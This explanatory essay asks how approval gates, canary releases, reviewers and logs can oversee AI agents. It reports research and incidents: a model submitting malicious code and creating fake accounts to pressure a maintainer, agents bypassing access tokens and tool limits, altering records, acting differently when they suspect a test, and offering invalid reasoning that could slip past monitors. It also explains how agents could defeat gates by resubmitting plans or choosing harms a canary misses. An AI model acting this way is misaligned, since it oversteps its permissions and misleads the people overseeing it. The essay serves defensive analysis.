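An engineer who proposes a change usually wants the service to keep working, if only because she may have to fix it when it fails. An AI agent may instead have learned to seek approval. Developers train many models by *reinforcement learning*, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can score well by learning to do the task or by learning to work out what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, the results don't show which of these the model has learned.

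Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in its training and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and blog posts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were swapped. Both copies then got a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might have recognised such a prompt as a test.

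| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe a product that customers used, and the trend was weaker in some other tests. But the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted the grader would favor. Højmark and colleagues also count as graders the monitors that check a model in everyday use, and an approval gate would fit the same definition.

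The 9% is partly encouraging because the late version usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents said the company's leaders preferred a finished task. A gate could therefore strongly influence such a model, but only on what the gate checks. The online shop's rule for merging accounts requires two matching details, so an agent that aims for approval has a reason to find them, but not to consider whether they belong to two people, such as a father and son who share a name and a phone number.

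An agent can also get a bad plan through a gate by repeatedly revising and resubmitting it. If a gate stops 90% of bad plans and each revision is an independent attempt, the chance that at least one of ten revisions passes is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. Most engineers would give up or ask for advice long before the tenth revision. A company can limit the number of resubmissions and show the reviewer all the rejected versions.

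Operators have never fully trusted the people who write changes, which is partly why they use segregation of duties. The same defence applies to agents, but it may need to be stronger. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 model on a hacking exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, but it was an attack on peer review itself. It may not be an isolated case, since AISI had reported a week earlier that it found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

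### Whether the first stage predicts the rest

A capable model can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use and may act differently in each, whereas being in a canary release doesn't make a faulty program behave better.

After the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target. It recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead, and what reason the model gave if it didn't.

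| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
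| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 hardly ever attacked, but they raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of their behaviour much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether the newer models behave better or are just better at recognising tests.

OpenAI's newer models attacked more often than its older ones. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tools were returning invented results, so it may have concluded that no real person could be hurt. A test can therefore mislead, because a model may behave worse than it would in normal use if it thinks nothing is real, or better if it thinks someone is judging its conduct.

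There is some evidence of the second effect outside hacking. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots, including on hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Two other models with downloadable weights also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. But the effect wasn't consistent. In one episode, a model wrote that it was probably in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, then followed the hazardous instruction.

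Asking an agent about its intentions doesn't solve the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its work just before the July attack, after adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they asked the model directly, it answered that attacking would harm a real person, so a reviewer who relied on its answers would have expected it to stop. When they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 pieces of evidence.

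Staged execution has an advantage over laboratory tests here because its first stage is real. The shop's first 40 customers look just like the next 400, so an agent has little evidence of which batch people are watching most closely. The team should also watch every batch equally closely. Software teams tend to relax as a release proceeds. AWS, for example, puts its longest wait early in a release, which makes sense for an ordinary fault but would give an agent a reason to behave well during that period.

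Teams should also treat any widening of an agent's permissions between stages as a separate change that needs its own trial. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but the reasons it gave were mostly practical obstacles. A model like that could behave well with little access and badly once it has more.

### Executors that look for a way round

If the cloud refuses an action, Terraform reports an error and exits. A person who lacks permission usually asks for it. An agent may look for another route, as the one at PocketOS did when it found a powerful token in an unrelated file. (Kiro's deletion at AWS was a simpler case, because the engineer's role put no restriction in its way.)

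Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of such behaviour by its Claude models. Claude got round access tokens or fees to reach organisations' data, evaded limits on its own web-reading tool, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Many businesses couldn't do the same, because their agents need the web to do their jobs.

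Written prohibitions help, but not enough. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That 12% failure rate would be too high for a lock on a production database. The researchers note, however, that such an order would normally be in the user's instructions or the model's standing instructions, where it might carry more weight.

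The best reply is that a company can control an AI executor more tightly than it could control an employee. It can grant permissions that cover a single task and expire within the hour, and it can record every command. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into types) that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an action, it stops that action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task is important because an agent that is only blocked from one action can try another.

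Such boundaries seem to hold if engineers set them up correctly. Anthropic checked recent internal evaluations run in its standard *sandbox*, a sealed-off environment for running programs, and found no case in which a model broke through to outside resources it wasn't supposed to reach. It also found that models had exploited configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a compromise of outside systems.

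Full logs are another advantage AI executors have over human ones, but someone has to search the right logs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had entered real systems during tests. That scan left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious. A person reading day and night, at one minute per transcript, would have needed more than 17 years to review the flagged ones.

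A log can also contain a persuasive excuse. Mythos 5 often wrote that its targets were simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues think that this kind of reasoning would probably have gotten past the monitor Anthropic was using in a similar incident. Across the models they tested, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm, so a monitor that searched for it would have missed many attacks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team discovered the July incident when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, a signal that didn't depend on anything the agents had written.

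### Actions that happen only once

A canary release needs many similar units, such as the shop's 400,000 accounts. A company negotiating a merger has only one counterpart, who will remember the first offer. A newspaper can't take back a secret after showing it to 1% of its readers, and a central bank can't try out an interest rate on a random tenth of the country.

Some policies do allow a trial, but often with very few units. Suppose a government tests a new benefit rule in half of a small group of similar towns. Even if the rule makes no difference, every pilot town could do worse than all the others by chance.

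| Pilot towns | Comparison towns | Chance that every pilot town does worse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.4% |

With only two pilot towns and two comparison towns, even the clearest possible result is weak evidence. Towns also differ from one another more than servers do, and people in the comparison towns may read about the pilot and change their plans.

Software companies also have components that exist in only one copy, and some of their worst outages involved one, such as Facebook's backbone or DynamoDB's main DNS name for a region. Software change management was already a weak precedent for such components before AI agents existed.

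Many one-off plans still contain parts that a team can repeat or reverse. An AI negotiator could draft offers within a price range that people have approved, while a person keeps the power to sign. A publisher could show a report to five readers under a confidentiality agreement before publishing it. In both cases, the irreversible step comes last, as in AWS's two-phase deployments. People can also write down in advance what they expect at each checkpoint, and stop if it doesn't happen. For example, a factory project could pause if its supplier hasn't agreed to a delivery date by March. This is a weaker test than a control group, because the supplier might be late to agree for reasons unrelated to the plan.

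Drexler's examples of suitable tasks differ in how easily they can be staged. Drug development resembles a staged rollout quite closely, since it involves trials in stages, often with control groups. Building a factory doesn't, although a company might run one production line before it installs the rest. A decision that can't be tried on a smaller scale can only be checked before execution, and engineers added canaries because such checks kept missing faults.

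### More changes than reviewers can understand

In the FCA's review of UK financial firms, 1.6% of changes caused an incident. At that rate, a firm that makes 35,000 changes a year has 560 incidents. If AI agents increase the number of changes tenfold and the rate stays the same, the firm has 5,600 incidents.

| Changes a year | Incident rate | Incidents a year | Incidents a day |
|---|---|---|---|
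| 35,000 | 1.6% | 560 | 1.5 |
| 350,000 | 1.6% | 5,600 | 15 |
| 350,000 | 0.8% | 2,800 | 8 |
| 350,000 | 0.16% | 560 | 1.5 |

If the firm went from 35,000 changes to 350,000, its agents would have to be ten times as reliable per change just to keep the number of incidents from rising. Reviewing 35,000 changes at ten minutes each takes about 5,800 hours, a year's work for three or four people. Reviewing 350,000 would require about 35 reviewers, or leave the existing ones with one minute per change.

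A minute isn't long enough to check an agent's explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models used to conclude that the maintainer in the July incident wasn't a real person. In one, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a settings file for an AI coding tool, though many human programmers have that file too. A hurried reviewer might well accept the argument because it sounds like careful detective work.

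Every invalid argument the researchers saw supported the conclusion that let the model continue. If the errors had been merely careless, some would probably have favoured stopping. Reviewers could keep a record of an agent's mistakes and treat it as a warning sign if nearly all of them favour going ahead.

But the number of human decisions doesn't have to grow as fast as the number of changes. The shop's reviewer read only a sample of the merges, companies already authorise standard changes in advance, and automated tests can check every change, however many there are. The incident rate may also fall. The FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had more success, and agents can easily divide their work into small pieces. If most of the extra changes are trivial, such as correcting a spelling mistake on a help page, the firm's average incident rate will drop even if nobody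 improves the gates.

### Reviewers who miss the same faults

A company that can't hire enough reviewers will probably use AI for some of the reviewing. How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether the two miss different faults. If each misses 10% of faults and their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both (10% × 10%). If they miss the same faults, 10% get past both, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

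Real reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes. If each misses a share *m* of the faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

Suppose 2% of the firm's 350,000 changes, or 7,000, contain a fault.

| Correlation (ρ) | Both reviewers miss | Faulty changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 70 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 385 |
| 1 | 10% | 700 |

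Two copies of one model, given the same information, are likely to be near the bottom of the table. Models from different companies should do better, but they can share weaknesses. Järviniemi and colleagues asked models from both Anthropic and OpenAI about the maintainer, and all of them gave some invalid arguments.

Reviewers can also fail together because each relies on the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

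The teams' programs caught fewer cases than a single agent's. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and about 35 points lower with two Opus models. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and more likely to ignore or excuse any harm they found. Statistically, differences in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap. On a second task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had a gap of only 3 points, and these behaviours explained less of the difference.

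Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried pairing each programmer with a reviewer, having programmers review each other, and sending everything to the manager, each with and without instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

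The study didn't measure whether reviewers missed the same faults, and it covered only Anthropic's models. But its finding about checking less could matter just as much. Suppose two reviewers each examine only a randomly chosen half of the changes because the other is there, and each misses 10% of the faults in that half. Each then misses 55% of all faults. Even if their misses are independent, about 30% of faults (55% × 55%) get past both, while a single reviewer who examined everything would miss 10%.

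This is also a difficulty for Drexler's proposal, which relies on dividing work among agents with narrow tasks. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 consulting and software tasks and found that agents working on narrow parts of a problem lost sight of ethical limits that applied to the whole, and that well-behaved agents failed to correct badly behaved ones. Narrow tasks may still give each agent less opportunity to gather power, as Drexler argues, but somebody has to be responsible for the combined result.

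Software teams have the same problem with people and tools. CrowdStrike's tests and its validation program, for example, both missed the same fault. Teams usually address this by combining checks that work in different ways, such as peer review and a canary release.

Companies can also measure how often their reviewers miss the same faults. A company could plant 200 known faults in a test set and give it to two AI reviewers. If each misses 20 and the misses are independent, they should have about two in common. If they have 15 in common, the second reviewer adds little, because it catches only five of the 20 faults the first one missed. This test is much easier to repeat with AI reviewers than with people, who get tired and remember the answers.

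### Mistakes and strategy

The record of software operations is most informative about ordinary mistakes. If an agent misreads a setting, the resulting fault is much like one an engineer would cause and no harder to detect, so the share of faults that companies report catching should be a reasonable guide.

Those rates are weak evidence of how well the gates would stop an agent that understands them and chooses its actions to get past them. The faults that Gandalf caught at Azure were not designed to evade it. If a canary catches 90% of accidental faults, an agent that knows what the canary measures could choose from the 10% it misses, and the canary might catch almost none of that agent's harmful actions. Accidental harm can already get through if it is slow or if no metric measures it. The published outage record contains hardly any cases of someone deliberately exploiting these gaps.

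Operators do defend against malicious insiders, and those defences carry over fairly well to AI-generated plans. A second approval, narrow permissions and a log that the author can't edit make it harder for one bad actor to do damage, whether a person or a program. Canaries detect prompt, measurable harm whatever the motive, because a crashed login page looks the same on the graphs whether or not someone intended it. Limits on damage carry over even better because they don't rely on detecting anything. For example, the shop's hourly limit applies no matter why the executor is hiding accounts.

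AI agents are riskier than human insiders in some ways and easier to manage in others. Most employees are honest, and a dishonest one has to fear dismissal or prison. If a model has a bad tendency, every copy shares it, possibly including the copy that reviews the work. However, a company can withdraw every copy at once. It can also replay the same situation dozens of times with small variations, as AISI did with Mythos 5, which no employer can do with a suspect employee.

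In most of the published incidents, the agent seems to be trying to finish its task and to treat a limit as one more obstacle, which is something between a mistake and a strategy. Järviniemi and colleagues think this is the most likely explanation for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, though they had no access to details of its training. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the models never strayed from their exercises or tried to hide evidence, and sometimes they tried to stop. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, looked for sabotage of safety research by four older models working as coding assistants and confirmed none. Tight permissions and automatic stops are a good response to an agent that is merely determined to finish its task.

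Anthropic has also published case studies of worse behaviour, in which agents altered records and hid a code change, and the fake accounts in July were an attempt to deceive a reviewer. It is hard to know how common such behaviour is, because people only know about the incidents that were caught.

A company can get better evidence by attacking its own gates. It could ask a team of people and AI agents to try to get harmless but forbidden plans approved, then count how many get through. UK AISI runs similar exercises against the monitors that leading AI companies use on their own models. The company would then know how often its gates catch deliberate attempts to get past them, which it can't learn from a record of accidental outages.
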